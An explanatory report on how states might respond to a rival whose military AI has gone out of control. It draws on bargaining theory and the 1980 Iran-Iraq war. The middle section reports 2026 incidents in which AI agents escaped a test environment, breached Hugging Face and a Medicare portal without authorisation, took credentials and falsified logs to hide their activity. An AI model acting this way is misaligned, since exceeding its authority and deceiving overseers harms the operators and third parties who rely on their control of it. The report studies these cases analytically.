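# Attacking or helping a rival that has lost control of its military AI

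## What happens to a state's forces when it loses control of its military AI?

A runaway military AI is one that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot promptly correct or stop. Armed forces already use AI to sort intelligence, plan operations and guide weapons, so a runaway system could disable a state's forces or make its weapons fire on their own side. The state's rivals would then have to choose between attacking it, holding back and helping it. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported an armed force disabled by its own AI, so the evidence about this choice is indirect. It includes the theory of why states fight when they could bargain, past attacks on countries in internal crisis, exercises with officials, and a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI companies lost control of their own systems.

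Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, count as military AI any system that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. This includes both a drone's guidance software and a commercial chatbot used by an analyst. They describe contractors' software that assigns tasks to drones and shows soldiers the steps from finding a target to hitting it. They also describe the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and commanders of all its services and use AI to process the incoming data for commanders. Part of the plan is to include the nuclear forces' command and communications.

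Ukraine's defence ministry said in August 2026 that its forces were using more than 70 AI and computer vision systems to strike targets, according to Thorne in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*. Such software lets a drone finish its attack even if jamming cuts the link to its operator. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* on documents that show the US military trying to deploy autonomous agents (AI models that carry out long chains of actions by themselves) to hack its adversaries.

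"Loss of control" usually means that people can no longer constrain what an AI does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. By this definition, if radars give a headquarters a false picture, its commanders have lost control even if every gun still fires on their orders. In this account, control comes in degrees and depends on who holds it and at what level, so a general staff could lose control of its drones but keep control of its submarines. Enough disruption can also make people lose control without any AI gaining it.

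Suppose Calder and Brant, two invented states of similar strength, both claim a chain of islands that Calder holds. Calder's forces depend on an AI system that plans flights, routes supplies and directs drones. One night the system starts cancelling orders and redirecting drones, and the officers on duty cannot override it. By morning most of Calder's air force is stuck on the ground. Calder also has a few nuclear-armed submarines, whose crews receive orders over an older, separate radio link. Dunmore, a larger state farther away, has a defence treaty with Calder.

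In this story, Calder is the weakened state and Brant is the watching state. Dunmore is a third power, any other state that could affect the outcome by joining in, deterring, mediating or acting elsewhere. The submarines are Calder's retaliatory force, the weapons it can still use after an attack. Brant has a window of opportunity if it is more likely to win now than it was last week or will be once Calder has made repairs. If Brant times its attack to take advantage of that temporary weakness, the attack is opportunistic.

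Brant could attack by landing on the islands or striking the submarines' bases. It could hold back and watch, probably with its own forces on alert, which nervous officers in Calder could take for preparation to attack. Or it could help, with anything from a promise not to move or a telephone call about what its satellites have picked up to engineers and equipment.

### Four conditions of the weakened state

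How much Brant could gain depends on what has gone wrong in Calder. The recovery times below are estimates based on reasoning, because there is no public record of an armed force recovering from anything like this.

In an *outage*, the systems stop working. Calder loses speed and coordination, but it still has its crews, aircraft and ammunition. Staff officers go back to telephones and paper maps, and how well they manage depends on whether they have kept practising. Calder might be working again within hours or days if they have and the fault is easy to find, but it could take weeks if the old procedures have been forgotten. Analysts in Brant would see fewer flights and less radio traffic, as they would during a radio-silence exercise or in the last days before a surprise attack.

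In a *precautionary switch-off*, Calder loses the same functions, but its government has chosen to give them up and can restore them. If Brant's troops land on the islands, Calder's government may well decide that a suspect AI system is less dangerous than an invasion and turn it back on, so Brant's attack could end the weakness it was meant to exploit. The machines might restart within minutes, though Calder could take months to regain confidence in them. From outside, a switch-off would look orderly, with units returning to base in sequence and perhaps a public notice. Calder might also be able to hide it.

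Neither an outage nor a switch-off requires a runaway system. A bug can cause an outage, and a state may switch off its AI on suspicion alone. This section covers both because they can create the same period of vulnerability.

Calder is much worse off if the system *acts against its own side*, for instance by sending drones against Calder's depots or false orders to its brigades. Calder then loses equipment and can't trust what survives, since no officer can be sure which orders and map positions are genuine. To recover, Calder has to check every machine the system could reach, which would probably take weeks at least and quite possibly many months. The tools for checking may also be suspect. When OpenAI's agents got loose inside the company's own network in July 2026, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw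 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An outsider would notice this condition soonest, from fires at bases and units shooting at each other, though these also look a lot like a civil war.

The last possibility is that the system *acts against anyone within reach*. Harm that it does outside Calder is called spillover. Calder's government no longer decides whom it is at war with, which is a more basic loss than firepower. Its recovery no longer depends on its engineers alone, because a neighbour under fire may shoot back before they finish. Brant would learn of this condition by being hit, and its radar operators could not tell from an incoming Calder missile whether a human had ordered the launch.

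### The nearest evidence

In the closest military case that has been publicly reported, people believed a chatbot's error. While the United States was at war with Iran in the spring of 2026, an analyst with its special operations forces used a chatbot to analyse intelligence on a Chinese vessel in the region. The chatbot falsely answered that the vessel carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst then had AI write this up in the usual format for intelligence reports. As Thorne recounts from a CNN investigation, aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when an official found the mistake. A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", and Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, also quotes this remark. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, but nobody had lost control of it, and the humans could have stopped at any point, as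 they eventually did.

The evidence on AI systems that actually acted against their operators' intentions comes from civilian cases. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models when the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They accessed some internal datasets, service credentials and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no tampering with the public models and datasets.

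At least three days before OpenAI noticed anything wrong in its own network, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion, contained it, went to the police and published an account on 16 July, without knowing whose system had attacked them. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. By OpenAI's own chronology, the company spotted suspicious activity inside its network on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day.

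OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alarm led staff to more of the same activity, and the people on call let the test continue. On 4 July, the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. Staff took it offline on 5 July, withdrew the agents' credentials, made repairs, and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again on 8 July, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believed it had recovered after the outage and switch-off, but the most serious incident came after the restart. A government in Calder's position could make the same mistake in good faith, and so could a rival that takes a restart as proof that control has been restored.

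The Australian case went more slowly. On 19 June, local time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. It did not reach individuals' medical records, Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report. Documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out day by day, show what followed:

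| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has the incident on record by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

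Here the operator noticed first, and only because the Hugging Face affair had made it search its old records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that by the hearing OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents with misaligned agents, and was still searching tests from as far back as November 2025 for others.

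The evidence about delays in noticing a failure applies fairly well to armed forces. A capable operator misread its own system for weeks, and a government agency missed an intruder for almost three months. Armed forces guard their networks more closely than a statistics portal, so they should detect a problem sooner. But a defence ministry has far stronger reasons than a company to keep a failure quiet, and it would be hiding the failure from the very rival that wants to know about it.

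The incidents are poor evidence that a runaway system would disable anything. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on the working of its products, so a rival that heard the company had lost control of its agents would have been wrong to conclude that it was paralysed. OpenAI had also deliberately turned safeguards off to measure the full extent of the models' abilities. Armed forces seem likely to run hacking agents of the kind Biddle describes without such safeguards too, since an agent that refuses to break into computers is no use to them.

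### Why a rival may not know what has happened

Brant's analysts see grounded aircraft and hear confused radio traffic. An accident with Calder's own AI would explain this, but so would a cyberattack by another state, a coup, or a trick.

A cyberattack is the hardest of these to rule out. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from its own machines and could tell from them that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not who ran the agent or which model it used. Brant would have no such records from inside Calder. Even Calder's investigators might be unable to trust their own records, because an attacker could have falsified them. The agents in the Hugging Face case tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by the US broadcaster VOA. Calder's officers may well suspect Brant first, since Brant is the state with a motive.

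A coup also produces contradictory orders and a capital that doesn't respond, and people can still disagree about whether a malfunction or a human decision was responsible after the facts are out. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objects to the word "rogue" because people chose to switch off the safeguards and the system followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, says in the same report that the system "did this hack all by itself". Brant would face a harder version of this disagreement, because a general in Calder might have caused the chaos or might only be taking advantage of it.

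Calder might fake a collapse to draw Brant's forces into the open. Statements from Calder's government are weak evidence either way, because it would have reason to deny a real collapse and advertise a fake one. Signs that involve serious damage to Calder are better evidence. Staging a switch-off would do Calder almost no harm, whereas few governments would burn their own fuel depots for a ruse. Brant can therefore be more confident that the collapse is real if Calder's system attacks its own side than if an airfield goes quiet.

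The question might eventually be settled, but probably not soon enough. Although OpenAI and Hugging Face were working together, their first accounts described materially different routes of attack (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Two months later, the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* that OpenAI had been unaware of the breakout until the victim alerted it, but OpenAI (2026) says its own security team discovered the activity. The newspaper also quotes Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, as saying China is watching such incidents in the United States "very closely".

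A message from the weakened state could shorten the wait. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that they would still have to agree on a threshold for using it. Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides such incidents into accidents and deliberate attacks with AI, and a government would need to know which had occurred before it could tell a rival. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face break-in to recognise the agents as its own. If Calder's engineers can end an outage in two days, Brant will have to decide how to respond before either government knows the cause.

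## When does it pay to attack a rival that is weak only for a time?

Suppose Brant's analysts become confident that Calder's collapse is real. Brant is now more likely to win a war than it was last week. Calder's ministers know this too, and they would rather give something up than lose a war, so Brant can demand more. Brant would also save its own ships and soldiers if it could get what it wanted without fighting. Calder's weakness therefore doesn't yet explain why Brant would attack rather than make demands.

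Political scientists now usually start from this puzzle. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) reports that widely used textbooks now treat war as a failure of bargaining, replacing the older view that states fight because the gains outweigh the losses.

### Why a deal usually exists

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) uses two parties with $100 to divide to show why both can do better by making a deal than by fighting. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus the $20), so both do better under any split that gives each at least $31. A deal is possible because it saves the $40 they would together spend on fighting. This holds even when the parties are unequal in strength. If one has an 85% chance of winning, fighting is worth $65 to it and -$5 to the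 other, so both should still prefer a split of $75 to $25.

If Brant would win a war with probability p, both states prefer a deal to war whenever Brant's share lies between p minus Brant's cost of fighting and p plus Calder's cost. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. He assumes that governments don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize finely, which he thinks is usually true because they can add money or bring in other issues. In 1898, for example, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that there is room for a deal even if the prize can't be divided, because the two states could draw lots for it with the same odds as the war. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand it over.

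Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fight. A government may know things about its own strength that it can't credibly reveal, so the two sides disagree about what deal is fair. Or they may agree about everything and still face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

### Why Calder's promise is worth little

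Calder governs the islands, but suppose an old agreement splits the fish and gas around them equally between the two countries, which fits their equal strength. The runaway system then raises Brant's chance of winning a war from 50% to 85%. A war would cost each side 10% of the islands' value. By fighting now, Brant can expect 75% of that value (85% minus 10%) and Calder only 5%. Both would do better with a permanent agreement that gave Brant between 75% and 95% of the yield than by fighting.

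If Calder's weakness were permanent, the two governments could probably make such an agreement. Calder might offer 80%, and Brant could believe the offer because Calder would never be strong enough to take it back. But Calder expects to recover. Once the odds are even again, Calder can expect 0.40 from a war, twice the 20% it kept, so it will want to break the agreement. Brant's ministers can foresee this and may decide to attack while Calder is weak, even though both countries would prefer the agreement if Calder could commit to keeping it.

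Powell shows that this mechanism covers a wide range of conflicts, from coups to civil wars. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts between periods by more than the surplus, which is what would be left of the prize after each side received as much as it could get by fighting. If the rival recovered slowly, the two states could adjust their agreement a little at a time. But if engineers restore its air force in three weeks, the shift in power is large and rapid, and Powell predicts war.

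### The threshold

A simple version of Powell's argument shows how large Brant's temporary advantage has to be for an attack to be worthwhile. Suppose the islands yield 1 unit per period, and a period lasts as long as the window of opportunity. A unit received one period from now is worth δ today, so the islands' total value, including the current period's yield, is 1/(1 − δ). Brant's chance of winning is normally p and rises to p + D during the window. Whoever wins, Brant's losses from fighting equal a share d of the islands' total value.

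The most that Calder can hand over during the window is the entire yield of that period. Afterwards it recovers, and Brant goes back to its normal share p. The deal is therefore worth 1 + δp/(1 − δ) to Brant, while an attack is worth (p + D − d)/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ expresses them as shares of the islands' whole value, and attack pays when

p + D − d > (1 − δ) + δp

which is the same as

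**D > d + (1 − δ)(1 − p).**

The first term on the right is the cost of the war. The second is the value of Calder's concession, which gives Brant, for one period, the part of the yield that it does not normally receive.

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real pair of states. They are based on p = 0.5, d = 0.10, D = 0.35 and a government that discounts the future by about 10% a year. δ is then 0.9 for a one-year window and 0.99 for a window of about five weeks.

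| Share of the islands' whole value | One-year window | Five-week window | Two-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of attacking | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Value of the best temporary concession | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.5003 |
| Advantage of attacking | 0.20 | 0.245 | 0.2497 |
| Threshold for D | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.1003 |

In a one-year window, D exceeds the threshold by 0.20. In a shorter window the threshold is lower, because Calder has less time to make concessions. Two days of fish and gas are worth almost nothing compared with permanent control of the islands. With these numbers, temporary concessions could keep Brant from attacking only if the window lasted more than about six and a half years, far longer than the hours, weeks or months Calder would probably need to recover.

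In Powell's model, war destroys a share of what the winner gets, so his own formula for very patient states is D(1 − d) > d. When d = 0.10, D must exceed about 0.11, so the choice of formula makes little difference.

The size of d matters much more. Brant already wins half the time, so D can't be larger than 0.5, and no window would justify a war that cost Brant half the islands' value or more. Fearon points out that the cost in such a model is relative to the stakes. Losses that are small relative to the value of a whole province may be very large relative to that of a few islands, and 0.10 looks low for a fight between two modern armed forces over fish and gas. That figure leaves out retaliation by Calder's submarines, damage from the runaway system and intervention by Dunmore. The comparison also doesn't count anything that Brant might gain by helping Calder.

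### What Calder could offer that would last

The threshold is based on Calder returning to an equal split as soon as it recovers. Calder could credibly promise Brant somewhat more than half, because a recovered Calder can expect 0.40 from a war and so would accept Brant keeping up to 60% of the yield. If Brant could count on that 60%, the threshold would rise from 0.15 to 0.24 in the one-year window and from 0.105 to about 0.20 in the five-week window. With D = 0.35, attacking would still be better for Brant, though by a smaller margin.

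Calder might do better to offer something that Brant can keep without Calder's continued consent, such as money. In the one-year example, Brant would want about two years of the islands' yield on top of the temporary concession. That is a lot, but Calder might well pay it to avoid a war it is likely to lose, provided it could trust Brant not to take the money and attack anyway.

Ceding land is more complicated because it can change who would win the next war. Suppose Calder cedes enough of the islands to give Brant 75% of the yield. The agreement will survive Calder's recovery only if Calder then expects no more than 25% from fighting. If the cost of war stays the same, Brant's normal chance of winning must rise from 0.5 to at least 0.65. Gaining a harbour or an airstrip on the ceded islands might raise it that much, but gaining a few fishing grounds would not.

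Calder could reasonably worry that such a harbour would also help Brant to demand the rest. An earlier result of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, makes this worry seem less serious. If each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the stronger state can keep demanding as much as the other will concede without fighting, and the two never go to war. War becomes possible again if one piece of ground, such as a mountain pass, gives its holder a sudden military advantage. Powell calculates that this advantage has to be fairly large, at least d/(1 − d), or about 0.11 here. So Calder might rather fight than give up a harbour important enough to make the peace last.

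### Whether a victory would last

Brant may not be able to keep the islands if it wins them, although the calculation so far treats the win as permanent. Once Calder recovers, it could not only break an agreement but also use its working air force to try to retake the islands. If Brant expects a later comeback to reduce the value of winning by a quarter, attacking in the one-year window is no longer worth it.

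Levy, in *Preventive War*, makes a similar point about strikes meant to keep an adversary from crossing a threshold of military power. If the adversary can rebuild within a few years, the benefit may be too short-lived to justify the risk. This matters most in an outage, because Calder's pilots and aircraft are unharmed. If the runaway system has instead made Calder's drones destroy Calder's fleet, rebuilding could take years, and by then Brant could have fortified the islands.

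### Taking one island instead of fighting a war

Brant has options between full war and doing nothing, such as seizing a small area. In his book *Taking Territory*, the political scientist Dan Altman finds that since 1945 large conquests have become rarer while small, targeted ones have continued, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Before 1945, states that attempted conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. More recent challengers have tended to seize a small area and try to avoid a war over it, a strategy known as the fait accompli.

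The bargaining range suggests how much Brant could take this way. Once recovered, Calder would accept Brant holding up to 60% of the yield, and Brant already has 50%. Brant could therefore land on outlying islands that produce up to a tenth of the yield, and Calder would have no good reason to go to war over them later. If the garrison can't call for help and Brant loses almost nothing in the landing, Brant gains nearly 0.10. A full attack gains D − d compared with doing nothing, so the small landing is better whenever D is below about 0.20. The landing can be worthwhile even when Brant's advantage is too small to justify a war.

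Calder might fight over the small islands anyway. Fearon notes that a weaker side, such as Finland or the Chechens, sometimes fights a war it expects to lose to show others that it is hard to subjugate. A government that had just lost control of its own weapons would have a strong reason to show this. Its officers might also mistake a landing on one island for the start of a much larger attack. Even so, if Altman is right about how states now take territory, a quick landing on an outlying island seems more likely than an invasion of the whole chain.

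### The time needed to attack

An attack only exploits Calder's weakness if it arrives before Calder recovers. If Brant has to commit in advance and its forces have a chance q of arriving in time, its expected advantage falls from D to qD. With D = 0.35, q must be at least 0.43 for an attack to pay in the one-year window. In the five-week window 0.30 would be enough, but Brant is much less likely to be ready within five weeks, and within two days it could probably use only forces that were already at sea. The most dangerous windows therefore seem to last from a few weeks to a few years, which is long enough for Brant to move but too short for temporary concessions to be worth much. After a precautionary switch-off, which Calder could reverse as soon as Brant's ships sailed, q could be close to zero.

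Brant could also get its fleet ready and decide later. If it can turn the ships around when it sees Calder recover, a failed attempt wastes some fuel and causes a diplomatic quarrel instead of a war at even odds. But a delay that improves readiness also leaves less time to attack while Calder is weak. Japan's leaders faced this trade-off before they attacked Russia in 1904. Fearon recounts that the chief of staff put the chance of winning at fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately, while the navy asked for a two-week delay to even the odds at sea.

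### Not knowing how weak Calder is

Brant will have to guess at D. Suppose it thinks Calder's collapse is equally likely to be real, with D = 0.35, or exaggerated, with D = 0. The average is 0.175, which is still above the threshold for the one-year window. Now suppose an exaggerated collapse would be a trap, and Brant's chance of winning would drop to 0.3 if it attacked. D would then be −0.20 for an exaggerated collapse, and the average would fall to 0.075, which wouldn't justify an attack even if Calder offered nothing. A small chance of a trap would lower the average less, so Calder gains much from Brant's doubts only if Brant thinks a trap is reasonably likely.

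If the damage is less serious than it looks, Calder would like Brant to know, but just saying so won't convince Brant. Calder could prove that its air defences work by showing which radars and radio links have survived, but Brant would then know what to bomb first. Japan had the same difficulty before the 1904 war. Fearon argues that Russia refused to compromise largely because it underestimated the Japanese forces, and that Japan couldn't correct the mistake without explaining how it planned to win.

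Calder also has to guess how much Brant knows. Powell explains that a government in this position is more likely to have a larger offer accepted, but may give up more than necessary. The best offer usually carries some risk of war. Calder might therefore offer too little and be attacked, even though Brant would have accepted a larger offer that Calder was able to make.

Better information wouldn't necessarily prevent a war. Powell criticises accounts of war that rely only on uncertainty, citing Britain in 1939. The more the British government learned about Hitler's aims, the surer it became that it couldn't accommodate him. If D really is 0.35, removing Brant's doubts makes an attack more likely.

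The calculation also treats each country as a single careful decision-maker. Lake and Wan think the main challenge to the bargaining account is doubt about whether leaders are rational. Even a rational government may have interests that differ from the country's. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction chooses war over a deal that would be better for the country, because winning makes the faction more likely to stay in power. Leaders' interests can also favour restraint. Levy observes that politicians suffer the political harm from a war they start now but can leave the harm from waiting to their successors. He adds that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after a defeat.

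### Opportunity and fear of the future

So far Brant's motive for attacking has been opportunistic, since it wants the islands and sees a good moment to take them. Levy defines preventive war as the use of force to forestall an adverse shift in power, and sums up its logic as "better now than later". A preventive attacker mainly fears what a stronger rival will demand in future, and the current dispute is secondary. Levy distinguishes this from preemption, in which a state strikes because it expects an imminent attack.

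An opportunistic attack on a temporarily weak rival is also partly preventive, because the attacker expects the rival to recover. Calder's recovery would shift power against Brant, even if it only restored last month's balance. If Brant didn't expect that shift, it could take its time and bargain for a larger share of the islands.

The preventive motive becomes much stronger if Brant expects Calder to come back more powerful than before, perhaps because its engineers fix the system and go on to build a better one. Let g be the resulting fall in Brant's normal share. Attack then pays when

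**D + δg > d + (1 − δ)(1 − p).**

Here D measures the opportunity, and g measures the fear of the future. In the one-year window with g = 0.10, the threshold for D falls from 0.15 to 0.06. If g is above about 0.17, Brant has reason to attack even without a window. But if Calder gives up military AI after the accident and never regains all its former strength, so that Brant's share settles at 60% instead of 50%, the threshold rises to 0.24 and Brant has more reason to wait.

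Levy argues that states are more likely to respond with force to a shift in power they expect to be permanent than to one they expect to be temporary. His example is Britain in the mid-1930s, which chose appeasement because it expected Germany's advantage to pass. Calder is in Britain's position, since its weakness should pass if it can buy time. Brant, however, faces a lasting loss of its advantage once Calder recovers. The expected recovery therefore gives Calder a reason to make concessions and Brant a reason to reject them.

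But Brant's ministers may feel less pressure than this suggests. Levy cites psychological research finding that people take greater risks to avoid losses, and that political leaders take excessive risks to keep what they have. A government that had an equal split a month ago may not feel that returning to it is a loss. It would feel more like one if ministers had already announced that the islands were within reach, or if they believed that Calder's next AI system would leave Brant permanently behind.

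Even a government that fears long-term decline may decide against war. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment. The United States never started one, and Levy lists the Soviet nuclear programme among the adverse shifts in power that a declining state let happen.

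## Have states attacked rivals in the middle of an internal crisis?

Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980, about nineteen months after a revolution overthrew the Shah and while the new government was still purging his officer corps. This is probably the clearest modern case of a state attacking a rival in the middle of an internal crisis. Historians know far more than usual about the attacker's side because the US Army captured Saddam Hussein's files and tape recordings when it took Baghdad in 2003.

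### Iraq and Iran, 1980

Iran and Iraq had long disputed their border along the Shatt al-Arab, the river that connects Iraq's main port to the Gulf. In the early 1970s Iran was stronger, and the Shah was arming Kurdish rebels inside Iraq. In 1975 Saddam, then Iraq's vice-president, signed an agreement that moved the border from the Iranian bank to the middle of the channel, and the Shah stopped helping the Kurds. Saddam declared the agreement void on 17 September 1980, and his army crossed the border five days later. Iraq had made a concession while it was weak and took it back once the balance of power had changed, which is the commitment problem that Calder and Brant would face.

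By then Iran's forces were badly weakened. The revolutionaries had executed, jailed or dismissed many of the Shah's officers, and large numbers of soldiers had deserted. Most of Iran's modern equipment was American, and the United States stopped supplying spare parts after Iranian students seized its embassy in November 1979. In July 1980 the government discovered a coup plot centred on an air base and arrested many of its pilots.

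Iraqi military intelligence reported that month that Iran could neither launch a wide offensive nor defend itself on a large scale. In a recorded meeting on 16 September, Saddam told his advisers that Iraq had to impose its political will on Iran and could do so only by military means. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001*, which Woods, Palkki and colleagues wrote for the Pentagon, describes the collection that includes this recording.

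The intelligence report described Iran's peacetime forces fairly, but Saddam seems to have treated it as a forecast of how they would fight. According to Ynetnews' *'Saddam thought Israel was behind '86 Iranian attack'*, which draws on a New York Times article about the captured files, Iranian attacks caught him off guard and he was convinced that Israel was responsible. He apparently found that easier to believe than that Iran's air force still worked. The headline dates the attacks to 1986, but the text places them at the beginning of the war.

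Saddam's advisers were unlikely to correct him. In a Washington Institute discussion of the captured material, the historian Amatzia Baram explains that they thought they had to avoid bringing him bad news to survive. They rarely debated important decisions openly, and he often made them alone. In 1990 he told his leadership council about the invasion of Kuwait only four hours before the troops crossed the border. A government like this will probably overestimate D, the military advantage that a rival's crisis gives it.

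### Why Iraq attacked when it did

Iran's weakness helps to explain why Saddam expected to win, but scholars disagree about how much it influenced his decision to fight. Nelson (2018), in *Revolution and War*, describes the two usual explanations. One is that Saddam invaded for geopolitical gain when international conditions favoured him, which would make the attack opportunistic. The other is that he invaded to keep Iran from fomenting revolution in Iraq, which is closer to a preventive motive.

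The best argument for the second explanation is how long Iraq waited. The political scientist Gregory Gause points out that Iran had internal problems as early as 1977 and that Iraq tried to support the Shah instead of exploiting them (summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Devil Made Him Do It*). Iraq didn't attack when the Shah fell in early 1979 either. It went to war only after Iran's new leaders had repeatedly encouraged revolt in Iraq and taken practical steps to bring one about, and after Iraqi Shi'ites had shown serious discontent. *Saddam Hussein and the Iran-Iraq War*, a US National War College paper, treats the revolution as a direct challenge to Saddam's survival and quotes Ayatollah Khomeini's February 1979 promise to export it "to the four corners of the world".

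*A Border Adrift* takes the opposite view, that fear of a Shi'ite rebellion hardly affected Saddam's decision. The argument assumes that he did not tend to act rashly, which is hard to reconcile with Baram's account of how he made decisions. Oxford University Press' *Conflict Without Victory* lists several overlapping causes, including the oil province of Khuzestan, access to the Gulf and distrust of the new Iranian government, but suggests that Saddam's personality may have been the most important catalyst. According to RealClearHistory's *Saddam's War With Iran and Its Consequences* (2017), many observers see the invasion as a personal miscalculation that came from both ambition and a sense of vulnerability.

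The delay doesn't rule out opportunism, since a patient opportunist would also have waited. Saddam became president only in July 1979, and Iran kept getting weaker until the summer of 1980 as it lost first its American spare parts and then many of its pilots. What happened in 1975 suggests that provocation alone wasn't enough. The Shah had armed rebels inside Iraq, which was arguably worse than anything Khomeini had done by September 1980, and Saddam had responded with a concession. By 1980, Iran was much weaker and Iraq had spent its oil money on a larger army. Saddam probably needed both motives. Iran's hostility gave him a reason to fear what it would do after it recovered, and its weakness made 1980 look like the right time to deal with it.

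### How Iran recovered

Within about a week Iraq had occupied a strip of Iranian territory and offered a ceasefire, which Iran refused. The Iranian government released pilots from prison to fly combat missions. Volunteers enlisted in large numbers, many of them in the new Revolutionary Guards. Saddam had hoped that the Arabic speakers of Khuzestan would welcome his army, but most didn't. His troops needed more than a month to capture Khorramshahr, a port just across the Shatt al-Arab.

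Iran retook the city in May 1982 and invaded Iraq that summer. The war lasted until August 1988 and killed hundreds of thousands of people. Two years later, Saddam had just occupied Kuwait and wanted a quiet eastern border, so he accepted the 1975 agreement again.

*Pursuing the Aggressor*, a conference paper, notes that Iran's decision to carry the war into Iraq is still contentious decades later. Iran's decision points to a risk that the calculation for Brant left out, which is that a recovered Calder might retake its islands and then attack Brant's own territory.

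Revolutionary states in particular may fight better than they look. *Social Revolution, the State, and War* (Carter, Bernhard and Palmer, 2012) draws on earlier work that treats revolutions as modernising events that strengthen the state, and argues that such states should therefore be better at mobilising people and economic resources for war. Conge's *From Revolution to War* also stresses how well a revolutionary regime can extract resources and turn them into military strength. In 1980, an Iraqi officer could count Iran's jailed pilots and grounded aircraft but had no comparable way to count the volunteers that an invasion would produce.

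A revolutionary government under attack may misjudge the situation as badly as its attacker. Stephen Walt's book *Revolution and War* attributes the many wars around revolutions to a spiral in which the new regime and its neighbours are both insecure and overconfident. That fits Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980, and perhaps Iran's invasion of Iraq in 1982. But an attack does not always rally the country against the invader. Russia's army barely resisted when Germany advanced in February 1918.

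Saddam's mistake was common. Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, examined all significant uses of force between states since 1945 and found serious miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. In an earlier data set going back to 1648, the states that started wars won about half of them militarily and achieved their political goals in about a quarter. Lebow thinks information about the other side is often available but leaders ignore it. If he is right, a model in which Brant carefully weighs D against the cost of war will predict too few attacks by leaders who badly want one. These figures cover wars against all sorts of opponents, though, and attackers might do better against a state in crisis.

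### American policy towards the declining Soviet Union

In 1989 the United States watched a much bigger rival, the Soviet Union, lose its allied governments in Eastern Europe one after another. The Soviet economy was also failing, and some Soviet republics were starting to demand independence. The United States didn't attack, but scholars still disagree about whether its policy counts as restraint.

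Shifrinson (2020), in *Partnership or Predation?*, offers a theory of such cases. Most scholars expect rising states to threaten declining great powers, but he points out that some rising states have supported them instead. He explains the choice by two factors, namely whether the declining state could be useful against the rising state's other challengers, and how strong its military still is. Texas National Security Review's *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States* sets out the four strategies that he distinguishes. They fit the two factors as follows:

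| | The declining state is militarily strong | The declining state is militarily weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful against other powers** | *Bolstering*: limited help to slow its decline | *Strengthening*: determined efforts to keep it a great power |
| **Not useful against other powers** | *Weakening*: gradual, limited efforts to undermine it | *Relegation*: intense efforts to end its great-power status |

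In Shifrinson's account, a rising state decides whether to help or prey on a declining one based on how useful the declining state is to it. How hard it tries depends on the declining state's military strength, because a strong state can punish a rival that takes too much too quickly and needs less help to survive. His two main cases are Britain in the late 1940s and the Soviet Union from the mid-1980s. The United States had good reason to support Britain, which could help it against the Soviet Union. By the late 1980s, the United States had no other great-power challenger that the Soviet Union could help it contain.

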